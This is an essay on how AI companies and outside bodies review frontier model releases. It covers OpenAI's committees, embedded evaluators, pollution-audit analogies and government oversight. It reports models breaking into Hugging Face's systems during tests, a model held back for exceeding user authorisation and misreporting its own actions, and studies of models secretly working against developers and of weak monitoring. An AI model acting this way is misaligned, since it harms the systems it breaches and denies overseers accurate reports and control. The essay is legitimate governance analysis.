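OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 during tests, when no public release was at stake. But the company had faced repeated decisions about whether to continue the tests, and its review bodies could have influenced those decisions only if someone had told them about the warning signs.

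OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team had noticed some of these signs in late May. The leaders who handled a security response on July 5 did not know how significant the signs were, and testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company's technical report shows that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. At least some of the information therefore did not reach the people running the response, who were presumably much closer to the tests than the board committee was.

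The committee's documented role began after the damage had occurred. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident and receiving regular briefings on the new controls. It later said it would discuss the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI has not said what either body was told in May, June or early July.

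Members of Congress complained in a letter dated August 10 that significant questions remained unanswered (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). OpenAI released its full report two weeks later, but in September Not For Private Gain was still asking how the company had kept the committee informed.

Part-time directors can't hear about every strange test result, and the early signs may have looked minor. If the committee was uninformed, the fault would lie more with the rules on what staff must report than with its members. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. That suggests the old rules left some of this unclear.

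If a warning has to pass through three levels of staff to reach a board committee, and each level passes on 70% of the warnings it receives, only about 34% will arrive. Adding critics to the committee might improve its response to those, but the other 66% would still never reach it. Letting any researcher write directly to the committee could help more, though the directors would then have to sort through many false alarms.

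Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI has not said whether a review body asked for this or its executives chose it themselves.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best-documented case of an AI company refusing to release a model, yet even here the public does not know which body made the decision. The Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes it only to OpenAI. Saachi Jain explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but her explanation does not show that she made the decision.

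The evidence against the model is a little clearer. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than the previous version on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and one of whether it reported its own actions accurately. OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool.

Under OpenAI's rules, the refusal could have happened in several ways. The developers may have withdrawn the model before any formal review because they expected it to fail. The Safety Advisory Group may have objected and persuaded the chief executive. Or the Foundation's committee may have used its power to halt a release. Only a halt by the committee would show that people outside the company's management can stop a launch that management wants. The advisory group's remit is limited to catastrophic harm, and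 it is unclear how far these faults fell within it.

Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argued that a private company should not make such choices. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the refusal in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made". Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist in London, added that the information released so far does not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without knowing that likelihood, outsiders can't judge whether this was a false rejection.

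OpenAI's conduct changed after the GPT-4o update. In 2025, its tests for deception did not normally block a launch. In 2026, poor results on such a test helped stop one, which is some evidence that the company kept its promise to treat a model's bad behaviour as a reason to refuse release.

But the objectors had a much easier case to make in 2026. The researchers who worried about Astra could cite measurements that supported them, while the GPT-4o testers had only their impressions to set against favorable measurements. The choice of reviewers matters most when a model passes every test but makes experienced testers uneasy, and the Astra decision therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would now hold back such a model.

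### The dismissal of three safety researchers

News broke within days of the Astra announcement that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that an internal investigation found they had mishandled sensitive information. Some of it allegedly went to an outside AI safety organisation.

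On October 9, OpenAI said that the three researchers had committed a "breach of trust" and "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

The researchers gave a very different account in public posts and in their letter to the company's oversight bodies.

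| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that investigated the July incident | OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Agreements between companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and discussed the work with directors and senior executives |
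| Wang | Joint leader of the safety case programme | She accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's inbox that she had asked IT staff to remove, and she reported it within minutes |

Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking information about a new model design to the press. They had heard rumours about a board-level memo being shared, but said that nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them. They asked the company to honour its promise of access for outside evaluators, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Neither the company nor the oversight bodies appear to have replied publicly to these requests.

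Both accounts could be partly true. An AI company needs rules about confidential information, and the researchers may have broken one while believing they were following normal practice. They say OpenAI was still developing its policies for the July investigation while the work was under way. OpenAI calls the policies clear but has not published them or the findings of its investigation. It may have legal reasons to say little about former employees. It would be most useful to know whether other people who shared similar material but raised fewer safety concerns kept their jobs.

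The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports a precedent, the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner later said the company had told him that a memo he wrote about its security was the reason he was being fired rather than warned. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, told Fortune (2024) that people trying to publish research on the risks of advanced AI faced a "chilling effect". These are one-sided accounts by former employees, but they describe similar problems.

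According to the letter, 394 OpenAI staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter that called for tools to slow automated AI development. This is also evidence that staff could speak freely, but signing a general appeal with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than objecting alone to a launch planned for the following week.

### How the cost of dissent changes a panel's balance

The three researchers helped produce evidence about OpenAI's models and apparently did not vote on releases. Their dismissal could still affect votes if employees on a review body feared being dismissed too. The important factor is how many members will say that a model is unsafe when they think so, which readers can't learn from a list of members.

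In the earlier panel of seven, each member judges a system correctly 70% of the time and approval needs four votes. Suppose fear gives a member who privately judges a system unsafe a one-in-five chance of voting yes anyway, while members who judge it safe always vote yes. With the same members judging as accurately as before, false approvals rise from 12.6% to 37%, which is higher than if one member always voted yes and the rest voted honestly. False rejections fall from 12.6% to about 6%.

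Employees on the Safety Advisory Group risk more by speaking up than Kolter, a university professor who would risk a board seat but not his main career. If the employees stop speaking up first, the people who already wanted to release the model, and any outsiders on the panel, will have more influence.

Colleagues who don't know why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers may also avoid anything that resembles what they did, which might include talking to an outside evaluator about a worrying result. OpenAI could probably reduce the damage by explaining which rule the researchers broke, without publishing the confidential details.

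A company also can't ignore serious breaches of confidentiality by safety staff. Executives might react to a breach by telling safety staff less, and people who know less about a model will find fewer reasons to object to it. Protection for dissenters therefore works best when it covers the objection but not how the person handled information. An employee should be safe from dismissal for telling the board committee that a model is dangerous, but the company may still punish that employee for sending secret files to a journalist.

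### Cases at other companies

The other large AI companies have also delayed, limited or withdrawn products, but they have usually explained even less about who objected. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude the following March, after ChatGPT had appeared and the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. The delay was costly for a young company, but Anthropic published no record of any vote or disagreement about it.

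Meta and Google have each withdrawn an AI system or feature after releasing it. In November 2022 Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of criticism that it produced convincing nonsense. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. As with GPT-4o, the faults became obvious within days or weeks of release. Outsiders don't know whether reviewers at either company missed the faults or raised them and were overruled.

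Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with OpenAI, had reviewed the model. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, discussed the board at the 2026 trial. She said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Her argument is reasonable, because people who skip a review without consequences when the risk is low may do so again when it is greater.

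Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, reached other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, and attributes the Anthropic and Meta cases to an outside vendor's configuration mistakes. Axios reports that Anthropic announced its discovery of the breaches after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If Anthropic learned of the breaches only after that disclosure, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can't have known about them earlier. This again suggests that reviewers often lack information, however independent they are.

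### The limits of the public record

These cases are too few and too unusual to show how often AI companies make good release decisions. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, but it explained its approval at length only for the one it had to withdraw. The public learned of the committee's two formal delays because Musk sued the company. Other refusals have probably never become public.

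If outsiders are more likely to hear about bad releases than good refusals, false approvals will look more common relative to justified refusals than they are. Suppose a company makes five bad releases and five good refusals, and outsiders hear about every bad release but only one refusal. They will think the company gets it wrong five times out of six. But companies also have a reason to publicise refusals that make them look responsible, and harm from a release may stay hidden for years, so the record could mislead in either direction.

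Nobody has published a vote from any of these reviews, so researchers can't repeat the comparisons and recounts they made for FDA committees. They often don't know who the members were, either. When critics claimed that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026 broke California's AI safety law, OpenAI disputed the claim. Outsiders had no published account of the review group's deliberations against which to check either side's position.

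The record shows that a company can release a model despite its testers' unease, that a board committee can delay a launch, and that poor test results can stop one. None of the cases shows that different reviewers would have reached a different decision, because no company is known to have changed its reviewers while keeping the evidence and the commercial pressure the same.

OpenAI could soon improve the record slightly. Its agreement with the attorneys general requires a public report on its mission at least once a year, with the first due around late October 2026. Not For Private Gain wants the report to state when and how the Foundation's committee has delayed models or required changes. Even a yearly count of the models reviewed, delayed and refused would let outsiders calculate how often the committee intervenes. They would still need to know what happened to the models afterwards to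 judge whether the committee's decisions were right.

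## Outside evaluators and government reviewers

Even a yearly count of delayed models would be OpenAI's own account of its conduct. Outsiders can check such an account, but how much to trust them depends on who selects them, who pays them, what they may see, what they may publish, and whether they can stop a release. A reviewer can be independent in some of these respects but not others. A commercial ethics board, for example, belongs to no research institution, but the applicants choose and pay it.

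### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest causal evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their auditors. In the treatment group, a lottery assigned the auditors, and a central pool paid them a fixed fee. Independent engineers also remeasured some of the chimneys and pipes to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

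The usual system was largely corrupt. Auditors in the control group reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Their readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report a violation as a pass. The plants they audited then cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in emissions. Most of the cut came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

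Some audit firms worked in both the treatment and control groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on plants in the treatment group. So the new system changed how firms behaved, rather than merely bringing in more honest ones.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the treatment plants got the lottery, the central pool, the fixed fee and the repeat measurements together. The repeat measurements may have produced much of the effect, because without them an auditor with a guaranteed fee could save a day's labour by inventing the readings.

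Evidence from the bond market comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. Rating agencies used to charge investors, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's between those dates. When Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap closed. This wasn't a randomised experiment, and an issuer that pays can also threaten to take its business elsewhere, so the effect of payment can't be fully separated from the effect of issuers choosing their rater.

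The choice of evaluator can distort a review even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would miss a serious fault in a model 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the time. An evaluator chosen by lottery would miss the fault 30% of the time. A company that picked the evaluator with the fewest past objections would probably get the one that misses the fault half the time. A conscientious company might pick the best evaluator, but outsiders would have trouble telling which choice it had made.

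The Gujarat reform would be harder to copy in AI because its auditors measured a physical quantity with a legal limit, so an engineer could repeat the measurement to check their work. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make standard claims that an auditor could verify. Careless auditors are hard to catch when nobody agrees on what the correct result is. A second evaluator could still rerun a random sample of the first one's tests, which would at least expose invented or selective results.

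### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models from outside the company, shortly before release. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies promised to bring in embedded evaluators with access similar to that of employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, gives the main reason: the risks also depend on how a company uses and controls its models internally, which an outsider can't see by sending a model questions.

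Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a six-person team from the nonprofit METR had begun work. Under the terms, the team will publish its results, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the material and publish their conclusions.

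Anthropic likened the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is fair when it comes to access. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners. METR can also only report what it finds, while the examiners' agency can order a bank to change its practices.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also says evaluators should keep full editorial control, and asks each company to bring in several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

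METR is funded mainly by donations, so it meets the financial conditions fairly easily. Anthropic's choice of Accenture as another evaluator is more doubtful. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, announced a large partnership to sell AI services to businesses. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not hold equity in it or depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough not to depend on any one client, but the partnership looks very much like other significant business between them.

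Evaluators without commercial ties may have convictions that worry people who disagree with them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have come under attack for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long funded work on AI risk. An evaluator with such ties may be a critic by conviction, much as Pham-Kanter's exclusive advisers may have been proponents. Adding evaluators with other backgrounds, as the Forum's letter proposes, is probably better than excluding these evaluators, because few people outside this circle have spent years testing models for deception.

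### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and also intends to test the company's monitoring. Transluce is examining whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

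Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot in unusual detail. Transluce staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited written reasoning and many records of past training and tests. OpenAI covers computing costs but does not pay them. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

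| | Gujarat's usual audits | Gujarat's reformed audits | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who selects** | The plant | A lottery | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| **Who pays** | The plant | A central pool | Mainly METR's donors | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing |
| **What they may see** | The plant's emissions | The plant's emissions | Access similar to an employee's | Selected models, tests and records |
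| **What they may publish** | Report goes to the regulator | Report goes to the regulator | Findings, with narrow redactions | Findings on released models, with redactions |
| **Power to stop** | None, but the regulator can act | None, but the regulator can act | None | None, but the Foundation's safety committee can act |

OpenAI places considerable restrictions on what outside evaluators can publish. Transluce may not publish results about internal models, which may be the most capable and the least tested. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other private information. Apollo has similar terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI can have confidential evidence removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. That right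 matters because readers who know evidence is missing will trust a reassuring report less.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This keeps rumours out of its reports, but it might also keep out the concerns of an engineer who is worried but has no data, like Boisjoly before the Challenger launch. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so.

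OpenAI can ask for publication delays too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before an assessor makes them public. Security researchers have long given software makers this time, because announcing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The delay makes less sense for a finding that a company's monitoring is poor, because nobody can exploit that as directly and it may matter to a release decision the following week.

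The protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period is a required wait before someone may move between an evaluator and the company it evaluates, meant to stop people from softening a report to please a future employer. Under American law, a member of a financial audit team generally has to wait a year before taking a senior financial post at the client.

Rules about individuals do not cover an organisation that might sell itself to the company it evaluates. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The work could still make models safer, but the role is closer to that of a good engineer than a reviewer. Refusing so much money is some evidence of independence,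 though an evaluator that has received one offer may expect another.

### How much a clean report proves

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

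By early December, Apollo had also complained about the review's scope. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Reviewers rarely say this in public while a review is under way, and Apollo could do so only because its agreement allows it to describe the review's limits.

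A clean report is much weaker evidence when the evaluator has seen only some of the records. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that an evaluator who sees all the records would find it 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If this evaluator finds nothing, the chance of a fault drops to about 2%. If the evaluator sees only a quarter of the records, and the evidence is equally likely to be anywhere in them, the chance of finding the fault falls to 20%, and a clean report lowers the chance of a fault only to about 8%. The public might read the two reports in the same way. A fault found in a quarter of the records, however, is just as real as one found with full access.

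Outside evaluators who visit a company for six weeks can examine one set of tests, but the company may replace those tests soon after the visit ends. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

The most useful of Transluce's terms may be that its complete, unredacted findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. In Gujarat, honest audits probably reduced pollution because the regulator that read them could impose real penalties. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly argues that AI evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

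### What METR's reviews added

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments before METR staff moved into the company. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, METR read an unredacted version of the report and found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though some places needed more analysis. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), a later review of the risk that a model could automate AI research drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR said it expected Anthropic to make the changes to the public report that METR had anticipated in the updated review, and it published both versions of its review so that readers could compare them.

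METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated October 20, 2026, was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

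A vote would have recorded METR as agreeing with Anthropic even though they disagreed about the reasons for the conclusion, just as the FDA's old spoken votes recorded a conditional yes as a plain one. That disagreement matters a great deal in practice. Safeguards that make one model safe may also work for the next, but the argument that a model is too weak to do much damage may fail once the company trains a stronger one. Reviewers who accept the conclusion without examining the reasons may then approve the next release on an argument that no longer holds.

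Access also changed METR's opinion. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't check those examples, so they have to trust METR's judgment of them, but this takes less trust than relying on the company's judgment of itself.

The review offers little evidence about how outsiders can affect a release. It covered the situation in July but was published in October, and METR had no power to hold anything back. The review's effect depends on whether Anthropic's leaders, customers or lawmakers act on it. NPR reports that a later METR assessment, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, led to new calls for regulation, so at least some people outside the company read this work.

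### Third-party compliance reviews

In its reviews, METR assesses whether a company's argument about risk is sound. A compliance review has the simpler task of checking whether the company followed its own published rules. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for such an outside review roughly once a year. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that these reviews could make companies more likely to keep their commitments and give outsiders some assurance that they do. They also warn of drawbacks, including the danger of leaking sensitive information.

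Compliance is easier to check than safety, and an ordinary audit firm could do much of the checking. It could establish whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group saw a particular model, whether staff finished the required tests before the release date, and how often leaders overrode the group's advice. Nearly all the cases on record lack these facts. But a company can comply fully with rules that are lenient or, like OpenAI's rules on Critical models, incomplete.

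### Government testing and government power

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the government. Its work grew out of voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, which gave its predecessor access to major models before and after release. The companies do not pay the centre's staff, but because the agreements are voluntary, the companies keep much control over what the staff see, and testing gives the centre no power to block a release. In April 2026, the newsletter Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* bluntly criticised the quality of such testing. The companies have since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, though such a pledge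 still lets each company choose its own.

The federal government has nevertheless stopped a model, suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by order in June 2026. The suspension has since ended, and Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, in November. A government can therefore stop a model, which no embedded evaluator has the power to do. But a single order is a poor substitute for a review process. Unless the order comes with a published standard, other companies can't tell what they would have to prove to avoid a suspension.

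The European Union has gone further in writing down its rules. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose the most serious risks, signatories must run their own tests and also have qualified independent evaluators test the model. A company can skip outside evaluation if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed assessment. It can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

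The second exception is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company could exploit it by writing a call for evaluators that few would answer. Under the code, the company also still selects the evaluator, as Gujarat's plants did. The AI Act partly makes up for these weaknesses by allowing the European Commission to evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers concern models on the European market, so they would do little about a model that causes harm during training or internal testing, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

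In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for American legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government intervene earlier in development by blocking risky training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

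Blocking training is harder to do well than blocking a release, because the model doesn't exist yet. Reviewers would have to predict its abilities from earlier models and judge whether the company could contain it. They would more often block training that was safe and allow training that was dangerous. But if the model could do serious damage before anyone releases it, a review at release comes too late.

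### Capture, political control and delay

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The phrase usually means that an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Here the complaint is that a leading company wants rules that would burden its competitors. Anthropic already hosts evaluators, so a law requiring them would burden it less than it would burden a rival that has none.

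Amodei's proposals apply to frontier companies, which are few and mostly rich, so a well-chosen threshold would spare small firms. However, a company that is small today may want to train a frontier model in two years. Anthropic might benefit from the rule, but that doesn't show that the rule is bad. Lawmakers could ask whether a cheaper rule would reduce the risk as much. They could also have a public fund pay the evaluators, as Gujarat's central pool did, so that smaller companies would not have to.

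Regulatory capture is also a danger. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, and an official who hopes to join one may avoid angering potential employers. Cooling-off periods before officials can take such jobs help, but long ones would deter good candidates from government jobs. An agency that relied on several evaluators with different funders would be harder to capture than one that relied on its own small staff.

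Political control may be the more serious worry. Officials who can block dangerous models could also use that power to punish companies that have annoyed the administration, or to approve models made by its allies. The replacement of the vaccine committee showed how quickly a determined official can change who gives the advice. Supporters of government review can reply that written criteria, published reasons and a right to appeal would limit such abuse, and that a chief executive making the decision isn't neutral either. These are reasonable answers, but a court may take months to rule, and a blocked model could be out of date by then.

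One way to reduce the danger is to separate fact-finding from decision-making. Evaluators not appointed by the government could publish their findings, and an agency that departed from those findings would have to explain why. An official could still make a political decision, but it would be easier to see.

The objection about delay can be quantified. The panel of seven from the earlier example, deciding by majority, wrongly approves 12.6% of unsafe systems and wrongly rejects 12.6% of safe ones. Suppose a government reviewer must also approve, and that this reviewer is right 70% of the time, like each panel member, and errs independently of the panel. False approvals then fall to 3.8%, but false rejections rise to 39%. If 80% of systems are safe, the extra review is worthwhile only when a false approval is more than about 12 times as bad as a false rejection. That is presumably true of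 a model that could help someone attack a power grid but probably not of a slightly better chatbot, which is a good reason to limit government review to the most capable models.

The calculation makes the government reviewer look better than it is if that reviewer relies on the company's own test results, and worse than it is if a rejection only delays the release.

Deadlines are the usual remedy for slow reviewers, but they can lead to mistaken approvals. Since 1992 the FDA has had target dates for deciding on new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have subsequent safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data, and the drugs that take longest to review may be the hardest to judge, which could explain the result. Still, a law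 that gave officials 60 days to examine a model, and let the company proceed if they had not finished, would put the burden of proof on the reviewers.
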